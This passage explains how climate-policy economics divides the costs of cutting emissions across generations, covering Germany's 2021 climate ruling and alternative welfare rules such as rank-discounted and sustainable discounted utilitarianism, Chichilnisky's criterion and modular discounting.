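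Germany's Constitutional Court considered how to divide such a stock when young climate activists and others challenged the Federal Climate Change Act. The 2019 Act required a 55% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030, but did not adequately specify the cuts after that. The Court used an estimate that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards. The Act would have left less than one billion tonnes of this for the years after 2030.

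In March 2021 the Court ruled this part of the Act unconstitutional. Almost everything people do still involves emissions, so very steep cuts after 2030 could restrict nearly every kind of freedom. The Court held that one generation "must not be allowed to consume large portions of the CO2 budget" while doing little to reduce emissions itself, if this would leave later generations with a drastic burden and extensive losses of freedom.

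This test forbids only a severely unequal division of the burden of cutting emissions, as distinct from total costs. It does not require equal cost shares or any particular discount rate. Discounted utilitarianism could pass it if the optimal path included substantial early cuts. A policy that postponed most cuts because later people will be richer would be harder to defend, since higher incomes do not restore the freedom to emit once the emissions budget is gone. Higher incomes would help to pay for clean alternatives, though, so losing that freedom would matter less.

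Parliament responded within months by raising the 2030 target to 65%, adding a target of 88% for 2040 and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

### Whether later governments would keep to the plan

All these schemes depend on future governments. Under Kotlikoff and colleagues' policy, later taxpayers enjoy a better climate whether or not they repay the debt that financed the early transfers. But a default would not undo the compensation, because the early generations would already have consumed it. Apart from losses to any foreign lenders, a default would mainly shift money from bondholders to taxpayers living at the same time. The greater problem would be if savers expected a default and refused to lend in the first place.

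Later generations would fare worse if governments paid the early transfers and then abandoned the carbon tax. People in the next century would inherit both the debt and the damage. Abatement without sacrifice carries the same danger if the first generation reduces its other investment but fails to cut emissions. The transfers would be safer if governments paid them gradually, as emissions fell.

Governments face a different temptation with a climate fund, because its reserve has to last for decades while other needs seem more urgent. Fries mentions Germany's Climate and Transformation Fund as a precedent. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court annulled the transfer of €60 billion in unused pandemic borrowing to the fund because the transfer violated the constitutional limit on debt. Less than two years after parliament had approved the transfer, the government had to find other money or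 cut its plans.

The consistency property in Algaba and colleagues' theorem ensures that a later generation that reapplies the rule will get the same answer, but that generation can still raise λ and keep more for itself. A 3% limit has a similar weakness, since a government that dislikes the penalty can remove it from the calculation.

A constitutional ruling is harder to ignore than a model's recommendation, but it leaves parliament considerable freedom. In 2024 Germany dropped the binding yearly targets for individual sectors from its Climate Change Act but kept the overall targets.

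### Whether borrowing would reduce investment

Wind farms built in 2030 have to be built with the labor and materials available in 2030. A single country can borrow abroad and import what it needs, but the world as a whole cannot. People who lend money for abatement must consume less or invest less elsewhere.

In Fries and Quante's equations, abatement costs reduce GDP only when the loans fall due, so nobody gives anything up in the year of the abatement. If the loans instead displaced investment with a return of 4.4%, equal to the planner's consumption discount rate, a dollar of abatement would cost people thirty years later about $3.74 in lost output, not the $1.57 they repay in the model. DICE's planner can already pass abatement costs on to later generations by saving less, so loans on realistic terms would add little, and most of the faster abatement probably comes from the cheap credit.

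Broome's policy deliberately reduces other investment so that later generations pay for abatement. In *A World Climate Bank* (2016), Broome and the economist Duncan Foley proposed an institution that would issue bonds to finance the move away from fossil fuels. People who bought the bonds would have less to invest in other things. Later generations would be better off only if abatement returned more than the investment it replaced. In the two-generation example, the first four units of spending meet this condition, but a fifth would do more harm than good because it would prevent less than two units of damage.

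Kotlikoff and colleagues' model includes capital and its return, so their estimates account for lost investment. This makes the gain they estimate more credible than the apparent benefit of Fries and Quante's loans.

Fries's fund has nearly the opposite problem. Its reserve earns only 1.5%, and nobody in the model can invest it. A dollar would grow to about $2.10 in fifty years, compared with $9 at 4.4%. A real fund could buy shares and bonds, which would allow smaller contributions but expose it to market swings.

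### Whether poorer people would pay for richer ones

Equal cost shares require more from early generations than DICE's optimal path does. A contribution of 2.4% of GDP is nearly ten times the damage that DICE-2016's formula gives for 2020. With 2% growth and an η of 1.45, a dollar matters about ten times as much to someone in 2020 as to someone in 2100, before any discounting. A planner who valued both people's utility equally would therefore want each dollar contributed in 2020 to prevent about ten dollars of damage in 2100.

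Early abatement may well meet this standard because it prevents damage for centuries, but equal shares do not guarantee it. The objection would be much weaker if growth slowed or climate damage fell mainly on poor people. Governments could also collect the contribution through progressive taxes, so that the poorest people alive today paid nothing.

Geometric transfers are more vulnerable to the objection. If the first generation has an income of 100, the second has 200 and λ is 0.8, the first passes 20 units to people who are already twice as rich, whether or not the second generation suffers any damage. Broome's preferred policy also takes from a poorer generation to benefit a richer one, but only because each unit given up does more good later.

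Kotlikoff and colleagues' transfers run from richer later generations to poorer earlier ones, as someone concerned about inequality would recommend. But their rule that everyone must gain by the same percentage is awkward when applied across regions. In the 2024 model, India and other parts of South Asia suffer some of the worst damage from warming, while Russia and Canada benefit. Under the rule, people in hot, poor countries must therefore give up part of what they gain from a safer climate, and people in Russia and Canada must be compensated for losing the warming they would have benefited from.

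## Replacing the discounted sum with another welfare rule

Governments that judge policies by the discounted sum of utility can still use loans, transfers and climate funds to spread costs differently. Some economists want to replace the sum, because no choice of ρ suits every economy. A low ρ can require heavy saving from poor early generations, and a higher one makes consumption dwindle sooner in an economy that depends on a finite resource.

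### Discounting by rank

Rawls noticed that discounting can protect poor early generations from heavy sacrifices, although he did not accept it as a principle. It gives this protection only if later generations really are richer. Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, therefore apply the discount factor to a generation's place in the ranking from worst off to best off, whatever its date. Let x_[1] be the consumption of the worst-off generation, x_[2] that of the next, and so on. Under rank-discounted utilitarianism, the planner maximises

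u(x_[1]) + β u(x_[2]) + β² u(x_[3]) + …,

where β is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose three successive generations have utilities of 10, 20 and 40, and β is 0.5. Discounting by date gives 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Reversing the order gives 40 + 10 + 2.5 = 52.5, so the planner much prefers decline to growth. Discounting by rank gives 30 in both cases, because the sorted list is 10, 20, 40 either way.

The two rules give the same sum whenever each generation is at least as well off as the last, because sorting then changes nothing. Otherwise the ranked sum is lower than the discounted sum, because it gives the largest weights to the smallest utilities. So if consumption never falls on the path with the largest discounted sum, that path also has the largest ranked sum, and both rules select the same policy. Consumption keeps rising on the optimal path of standard DICE. Discounting by rank would therefore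 not change the unequal cost shares that Fries and Quante found, unless the planner also chose a β that did not match DICE's ρ.

The rules differ when later people are poorer. If δ is the rate at which the weight falls with each step up the ranking (δ = −ln β), the consumption discount rate between two dates is

δ × (steps up the ranking per year) + ηg.

If consumption grows steadily, each year's people rank one place above the previous year's, and the discount rate is δ + ηg, the usual formula with δ in place of ρ. If consumption falls, both terms are negative. Suppose it falls by 1% a year for a century and then quickly recovers to above its present level. With δ = 1% and η = 1.5, one unit of consumption at the bottom of the slump is worth about 12 units today. Under discounted utilitarianism with the same numbers, it is worth 1.65 units.

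People who care about equality face a dilemma in the usual formula, because treating generations equally requires a low ρ but aversion to inequality requires a high η. Under the ranked sum, δ and η both express aversion to inequality, and raising either one increases the discount rate for richer generations and lowers it for poorer ones. Zuber and Asheim conclude that egalitarians should favour Nordhaus's gradual policy if their descendants will be richer despite climate change, and stronger action than Stern wants if their descendants will be poorer. As β approaches zero, the ranked sum becomes maximin.

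Describing δ as aversion to inequality is less convincing when generations are almost equally well off, because ranks do not reflect the size of the gap. If consumption rose by a total of only 1% over a century, a planner with δ = 1% would still give people at the end 0.37 times as much weight as people at the start, before allowing for marginal utility, and so would a planner with ρ = 1%. Concern for the poor can hardly explain such a large difference in weight.

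The ranked sum also leads to changes of plan, because ranks shift once a generation has died. Suppose three successive generations have utilities of 20, 10 and 40, and β = 0.5. A project would cost the second generation one unit and give the third generation three. The third generation ranks last, with a weight of 0.25, so its gain counts as 0.75. The planner rejects the project because the second generation's loss counts as 1. After the first generation has died, a planner who ranks only the other two gives the third a weight of 0.5. The gain now counts as 1.5, so the planner accepts the project.

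Over an endless future, there is a further difficulty. If the first generation consumes 1 and everyone else consumes 0, nobody can sort the path from worst to best, because no last zero exists after which to place the 1. Zuber and Asheim extend their rule to such cases with the help of ℓ, the lowest level that consumption approaches or keeps returning to in the long run. Welfare is then

u(ℓ) + (1 − β) Σ β^(r−1) [u(x_[r]) − u(ℓ)],

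where the sum includes only generations that consume less than ℓ. The factor (1 − β) turns the ranked sum into a weighted average.

Generations above ℓ don't affect welfare, so in the example the first generation's consumption adds nothing. The rule thus gives up monotonicity, which lets it treat generations equally without contradicting Diamond's theorem. In an extreme case, one path gives successive generations 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on, while another gives them 1/4, 1/3, 1/5, 2/3 and so on. Every generation is better off on the first path, but the planner is indifferent because both paths contain the same numbers in a different order.

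### Counting the present only if it is worse off

Asheim and Mitra (2009), in *Sustainability and Discounted Utilitarianism in Models of Economic Growth*, had already proposed a rule that keeps the dates but limits when the present may weigh its own interests against those of the future. They call it sustainable discounted utilitarianism. Let W_1 be the welfare of the path from the next generation onwards, expressed as a weighted average of utilities so that it is comparable with the utility of one generation. Welfare today is

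W_0 = (1 − β) u(c_0) + β W_1, if u(c_0) is no greater than W_1,

W_0 = W_1, if u(c_0) is greater than W_1.

The first line is ordinary discounting. The second gives the present generation no weight if it is better off than the future. To calculate welfare, the planner starts in the distant future, where consumption has become constant, and works backwards one generation at a time.

The second line is there to satisfy a principle called Hammond Equity for the Future. It says that if the present generation makes a sacrifice that benefits all later generations equally, and remains better off than they are, the outcome cannot be worse. Suppose people today have a utility of 100 and everyone after them has 50. People today could give up 1 unit to raise every later generation's utility by 0.1. With β = 0.5, discounted welfare falls from 75 to 74.55, so a planner who maximises discounted welfare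 rejects the sacrifice. Under Asheim and Mitra's rule, welfare rises from 50 to 50.1. An egalitarian can support the sacrifice because it narrows the gap, and a utilitarian who does not discount can support it because endless gains of 0.1 add up to more than 1.

The table compares the rules for three endless paths, with β = 0.5 and weights that add up to 1.

| Utility of successive generations | Discounted by date | Discounted by rank | Sustainable discounted |
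|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, then 40 for ever | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20, 10, then 40 for ever | 22.5 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 40, 20, then 10 for ever | 27.5 | 10 | 10 |

A planner who discounts by date ranks the declining path first, while both alternatives rank it last. The alternatives differ on the middle path. Asheim and Mitra's rule gives more weight to the earlier of two poor generations, but unlike the ranked sum, it is time-consistent. The middle path also shows that the present can count even if the next generation is poorer, because Asheim and Mitra's rule compares the present with the welfare of the whole future, which is 25 here.

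Both rules lead to the same policies in the two standard growth models. In a version of Ramsey's economy where capital has diminishing returns, consumption grows as it would under discounted utilitarianism until the return on capital falls to ρ. If the economy starts with so much capital that the return is already below ρ, a discounted utilitarian planner would run the capital down, but under both rules consumption stays constant.

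In the economy that depends on a finite resource, consumption grows for a limited time and then stays constant, if a constant positive level is feasible. In the earlier example with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, when consumption is constant, giving up one unit today can permanently raise later consumption by only two thirds of the current return on capital, because the return keeps falling. With ρ = 1%, growth therefore stops when the return falls to 1.5%. Under discounted utilitarianism, consumption would rise for longer and then decline.

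These results are attractive, but the present generation's weight drops to zero as soon as it is even slightly better off than the future. If people today have a utility of 50.1 and everyone later has 50, the planner will take the extra 0.1 from people today in exchange for any permanent gain to later generations, however small.

### A test in DICE with uncertain damage

These rules differ from discounted utilitarianism only if consumption falls at some point, so their importance for climate policy depends on how likely a fall is. Dietz and Asheim (2011), in *Climate Policy under Sustainable Discounted Utilitarianism*, estimated this likelihood with DICE-2007. They treated eight of the model's parameters as uncertain, including productivity growth, population and the cost of clean technology, and ran 1,000 simulations with ρ = 2% and η = 2.

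Under DICE's standard assumptions, average consumption without climate damage rises from $6,667 in 2005 to $26,159 in 2105, so only severe damage or very weak productivity growth could make later people poorer. Dietz and Asheim allowed for more severe damage than Nordhaus did. They gave a 3% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by at least 6.3°C, compared with about 0.1% in Nordhaus's risk analysis. They also added to the damage formula a term that grows with the seventh power of warming. Under Nordhaus's formula, half of output is lost only at about 18°C of warming. With the extra term, half is lost at about 11°C in a typical simulation and at 6°C in an extreme one.

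Even so, consumption per person rarely fell from one decade to the next. The probability of a fall in this century was very small and almost the same whether or not governments cut emissions. In the twenty-second century, it rose noticeably if they did nothing, but stayed below 9%. It remained roughly steady if they limited carbon dioxide to 560 or 420 parts per million. In one simulation, the tighter limit made consumption fall earlier because cutting emissions quickly was so expensive at first.

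Dietz and Asheim expressed the value of each limit as a change in stationary equivalent consumption, the constant level of consumption that would be as good as the actual path.

| Limit on carbon dioxide | Discounted utilitarianism | Sustainable discounted utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| 560 parts per million | +0.2% | +4.7% |
| 420 parts per million | −0.67% | +3.83% |

Under the new rule, the planner would pay more than twenty times as much for the looser limit as under discounted utilitarianism, and would also accept the tighter limit, which a discounted utilitarian planner would reject. The two rules give the same values at ρ = 0 and differ more as ρ rises. Both limits still raise welfare under the new rule when ρ is 5%. A planner can therefore protect people far in the future without a near-zero ρ and the heavy saving that comes with it.

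But fewer than 50 simulations produce most of this difference. Under the new rule, the average gain from the looser limit is 4.7%, yet in 95% of the simulations the gain is no more than 0.72%. The simulations with the largest gains depend on assumptions about extreme warming that nobody can test. The result also depends on the order of calculation. Dietz and Asheim calculated the welfare of each simulated future and then took the average. If they had first averaged over the risks to each generation, later generations would have looked richer than earlier ones more often, and the disastrous futures would have had less influence. They leave open which order suits the rule better.

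Switching to the new rule changed the best policy less than one might expect from these percentages. Dietz and Asheim also searched for the best schedule of emissions cuts under each rule. The schedule under the new rule had much deeper cuts in the second half of this century and in the next, but with ρ = 2%, yearly emissions still rose for at least a hundred years under both rules.

DICE probably understates the chance that some people will be poorer than their ancestors, because it averages over the whole world. Dietz and Asheim expect their rule to make a bigger difference in models that separate vulnerable groups, such as farmers on poor land in Africa and people on low-lying coasts in South and Southeast Asia, from everyone else.

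### A term for the very long run

Graciela Chichilnisky's criterion keeps the discounted sum and adds another term to it. Chichilnisky (2010), in *Sustainable development*, starts by requiring that the ranking of policies not depend only on what happens before some date, which she calls a dictatorship of the present, or only on the distant future, which would be a dictatorship of the future.

Discounted utilitarianism fails the first requirement if utility has an upper and a lower limit. At ρ = 1%, the years after 2526 have 0.7% of the total weight. If one policy's lead over another by 2526 is more than 0.7% of the largest possible difference in total discounted utility, nothing that happens later can reverse the ranking, even if everyone is miserable from then on under the leading policy. Ranking policies only by long-run average utility fails the second requirement, because what happens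 to any finite number of generations doesn't change that average.

Chichilnisky proved that a criterion can meet both requirements by combining the two approaches. With a constant discount rate, the simplest version is

W = θ ∫ ρe^(−ρt) u(c_t) dt + (1 − θ) u_∞,

where u_∞ is the level that utility approaches in the very long run and θ is a number between 0 and 1. The factor ρ makes the weights in the integral add up to 1. Among continuous criteria under which trade-offs between two generations do not depend on anyone else's utility, every one that meets her requirements has these two parts, although the discount rate may vary.

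She illustrates the criterion with a forest that people cannot live without and that will die out centuries from now unless the first generations preserve enough trees. Suppose utility is 1 with the forest and 0 without it. Protecting the forest lowers utility by 0.01 in each of the first 100 years, and without protection it disappears after 600 years. At ρ = 1%, the loss is 0.0063 and the gain is 0.0025, so a planner who only discounts lets the forest die. If a tenth of the weight is on the very long run, saving the forest adds almost 0.1 to welfare.

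Under Chichilnisky's criterion, there is often no best policy. An example is a fishery in which a planner who only discounts would keep the fish stock below the level that gives people the highest long-run utility. Under the criterion, the planner can fish heavily for a hundred years and then let the stock recover, which secures the full value of the long-run term and most of the gains from heavy fishing. Heavy fishing for two hundred years is better still, because it increases the discounted term and leaves the long-run term unchanged. Postponing the recovery always improves the policy, but if the recovery never comes, the long-run benefit is lost.

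For a renewable resource such as this, Chichilnisky finds that a best policy exists only if the discount rate falls towards zero over time. The discounted part then gives the planner a reason to let the stock recover too. She cites experiments, which she calls tentative evidence, suggesting that people discount the distant future at lower rates. They applied rates of 15% or more to delays of up to about five years, 5% to delays of 30 to 50 years and around 2% to delays of a century. A rate that depends on the distance from the present is not time-consistent.

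The criterion also does little for any particular generation. The utility of people alive in 500 years still has only 0.7% of the weight of ours at ρ = 1%, and the long-run term would not change if they starved, as long as later generations recovered. Chichilnisky responds to doubts about an endless future by arguing that her criterion favors similar policies to equal treatment over a long but finite one. In many models, a planner who weighs a finite number of generations equally keeps the economy close to the best sustainable state for most of the time, and the share of time spent there grows with the number of generations.

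### Separating time from inequality

A more general approach is to choose an attitude to time and an attitude to inequality independently, then combine them. In *Intergenerational Discounting and Inequality* (2025, revised January 2026), Nesje and Piacquadio work out which welfare rules allow this and call them modular.

Their main step is to rescale time. Instead of reducing the value of later utility, they shorten later periods until equal lengths of the new "equivalent time" matter equally. In the University of Copenhagen's *Economists* (2025), a news article about the research, Nesje explains that it is "as if future people live shorter lives". With a constant ρ, year t moves to the point

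ω(t) = 1 − e^(−ρt)

on a scale from 0 to 1. At ρ = 1%, the next 69 years take up the first half of the scale, the following 69 years take up a quarter, and the first century as a whole takes up 63%. A planner who discounts at another rate, or at a rate that changes over time, uses a different ω.

After this step, the planner can swap consumption between any two periods of equal length on the new scale, whatever their dates, without changing welfare. At ρ = 1%, consuming 1 unit a year for 69 years and 4 units a year forever after is as good as 4 units a year for 69 years and 1 unit a year forever after. The planner can then apply any ordinary measure of welfare and inequality, such as those economists use for incomes in a single year.

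This approach requires the planner to be able to divide any period into two parts that matter equally, whatever happens at other times. At ρ = 1%, for example, the first 38 years of a century matter as much as the remaining 62. Nesje and Piacquadio prove that if welfare rises whenever some period gains and none loses, the modular rules are exactly those that allow such a division. They also prove that each modular rule has only one time scale and one way of measuring inequality.

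If doubling everyone's consumption doubles welfare, as it does when the planner measures welfare by an equivalent constant level of consumption, then

welfare = mean consumption × equity.

The mean is an average over equivalent time, and equity is 1 minus an index of inequality. In the example with 1 and 4 units, the mean is 2.5. The equity factor depends on how the planner measures inequality:

| Measure of inequality | Equity | Welfare |
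|---|---|---|
| Constant elasticity, η = 1 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Constant elasticity, η = 2 | 0.64 | 1.60 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.70 | 1.75 |

The first two rows are discounted utilitarianism in another form, while the third is a different kind of rule. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, depends on people's ranks as well as the gaps between their incomes.

For a family of rules that combine constant elasticity with ranks, the consumption discount rate becomes

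ρ + ηg + γg_r,

where g_r is the rate at which generations move up the ranking and γ expresses how much the planner cares about rank. If later generations are rising in the ranking, a positive γ increases the discount rate, and if they are falling, it reduces the rate. With γ = 0, the formula is the usual ρ + ηg, which Nesje and Piacquadio describe as a special case.

The usual formula is based on discounted utilitarianism, which adds up the utilities of separate generations. The relative weight of two generations therefore depends only on their own consumption and dates, not on whether other generations are richer or poorer. A planner who thinks that being the worst-off generation matters in itself cannot express this by choosing a different η. Changing η changes how much an extra unit of consumption matters at each level of consumption, but it still matters to a generation only according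 to that generation's own level. Two experts who agree on ρ, η and g could still disagree about the discount rate if they disagree about whether utilities should be added up.

This freedom adds another parameter to argue about, and Nesje and Piacquadio leave estimating their more general rules to future research. Their separation also does not show which attitude to time is right. With a positive ρ, people born later still count for less, because their lives take up a shorter stretch of equivalent time.

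### Dates and ages

All these rules compare people at different dates and mostly treat everyone alive at the same date as alike. But young and old people are alive together, and a planner who cares more about the future may also favour the young. Eden (2023) found that equal consumption at all ages is best only if society discounts the lifetime utilities of later generations at the same rate as people discount their own future utility.

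Suppose people discount their own later utility at 3% a year and the planner discounts the lives of people born later at 1% a year. A 70-year-old has lived 50 years longer than a 20-year-old, so the planner applies the 3% rate for 50 more years and multiplies the older person's utility by an extra e^(−1.5). The 20-year-old was born 50 years later, so the planner multiplies the younger person's utility by e^(−0.5). The younger person's utility therefore gets about 2.7 times as much weight as the older person's. If both rates were 3%, the two would get equal weight.

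However, this calculation assumes that the two people differ only in age. Young and old people also differ in wealth, earnings and health, and Buhai (2026) shows in *When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?* that a discount rate then does not determine whose interests count for more. In his example, giving one unit of resources to an old person adds 6 to social welfare, while giving it to a young person of a given age adds 8 if they are poor and 4 if they are rich. The planner therefore favours the poor young person over the old person, but the old person over the rich young person, at the same social discount rate.

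The answer also depends on whether the unit is resources or well-being. In Buhai's example, an extra unit of resources adds 2 units of well-being for the old person, 4 for the poor young person and 1 for the rich one. Dividing the social value of the extra resources by these private values gives the weight on each person's well-being, which is 3 for the old person, 2 for the poor young person and 4 for the rich one, so both comparisons reverse. Giving resources to the poor young person has more social value because they need them more, even though the planner gives their well-being less weight.

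Buhai then compared people aged 25 to 34 with people aged 45 to 54 in a calibrated model of saving over the life cycle. Matching people by age alone gave no clear ranking. When he compared only people in similar circumstances, every comparison favoured the younger person. But these comparisons fell into separate groups with no links between them, so the planner had to decide how to scale the groups before combining them. With one choice of scale, the overall result favoured the older people, although the result within the largest group that included both ages favoured the younger people. Without an agreed scale, the overall result could favour either age group.
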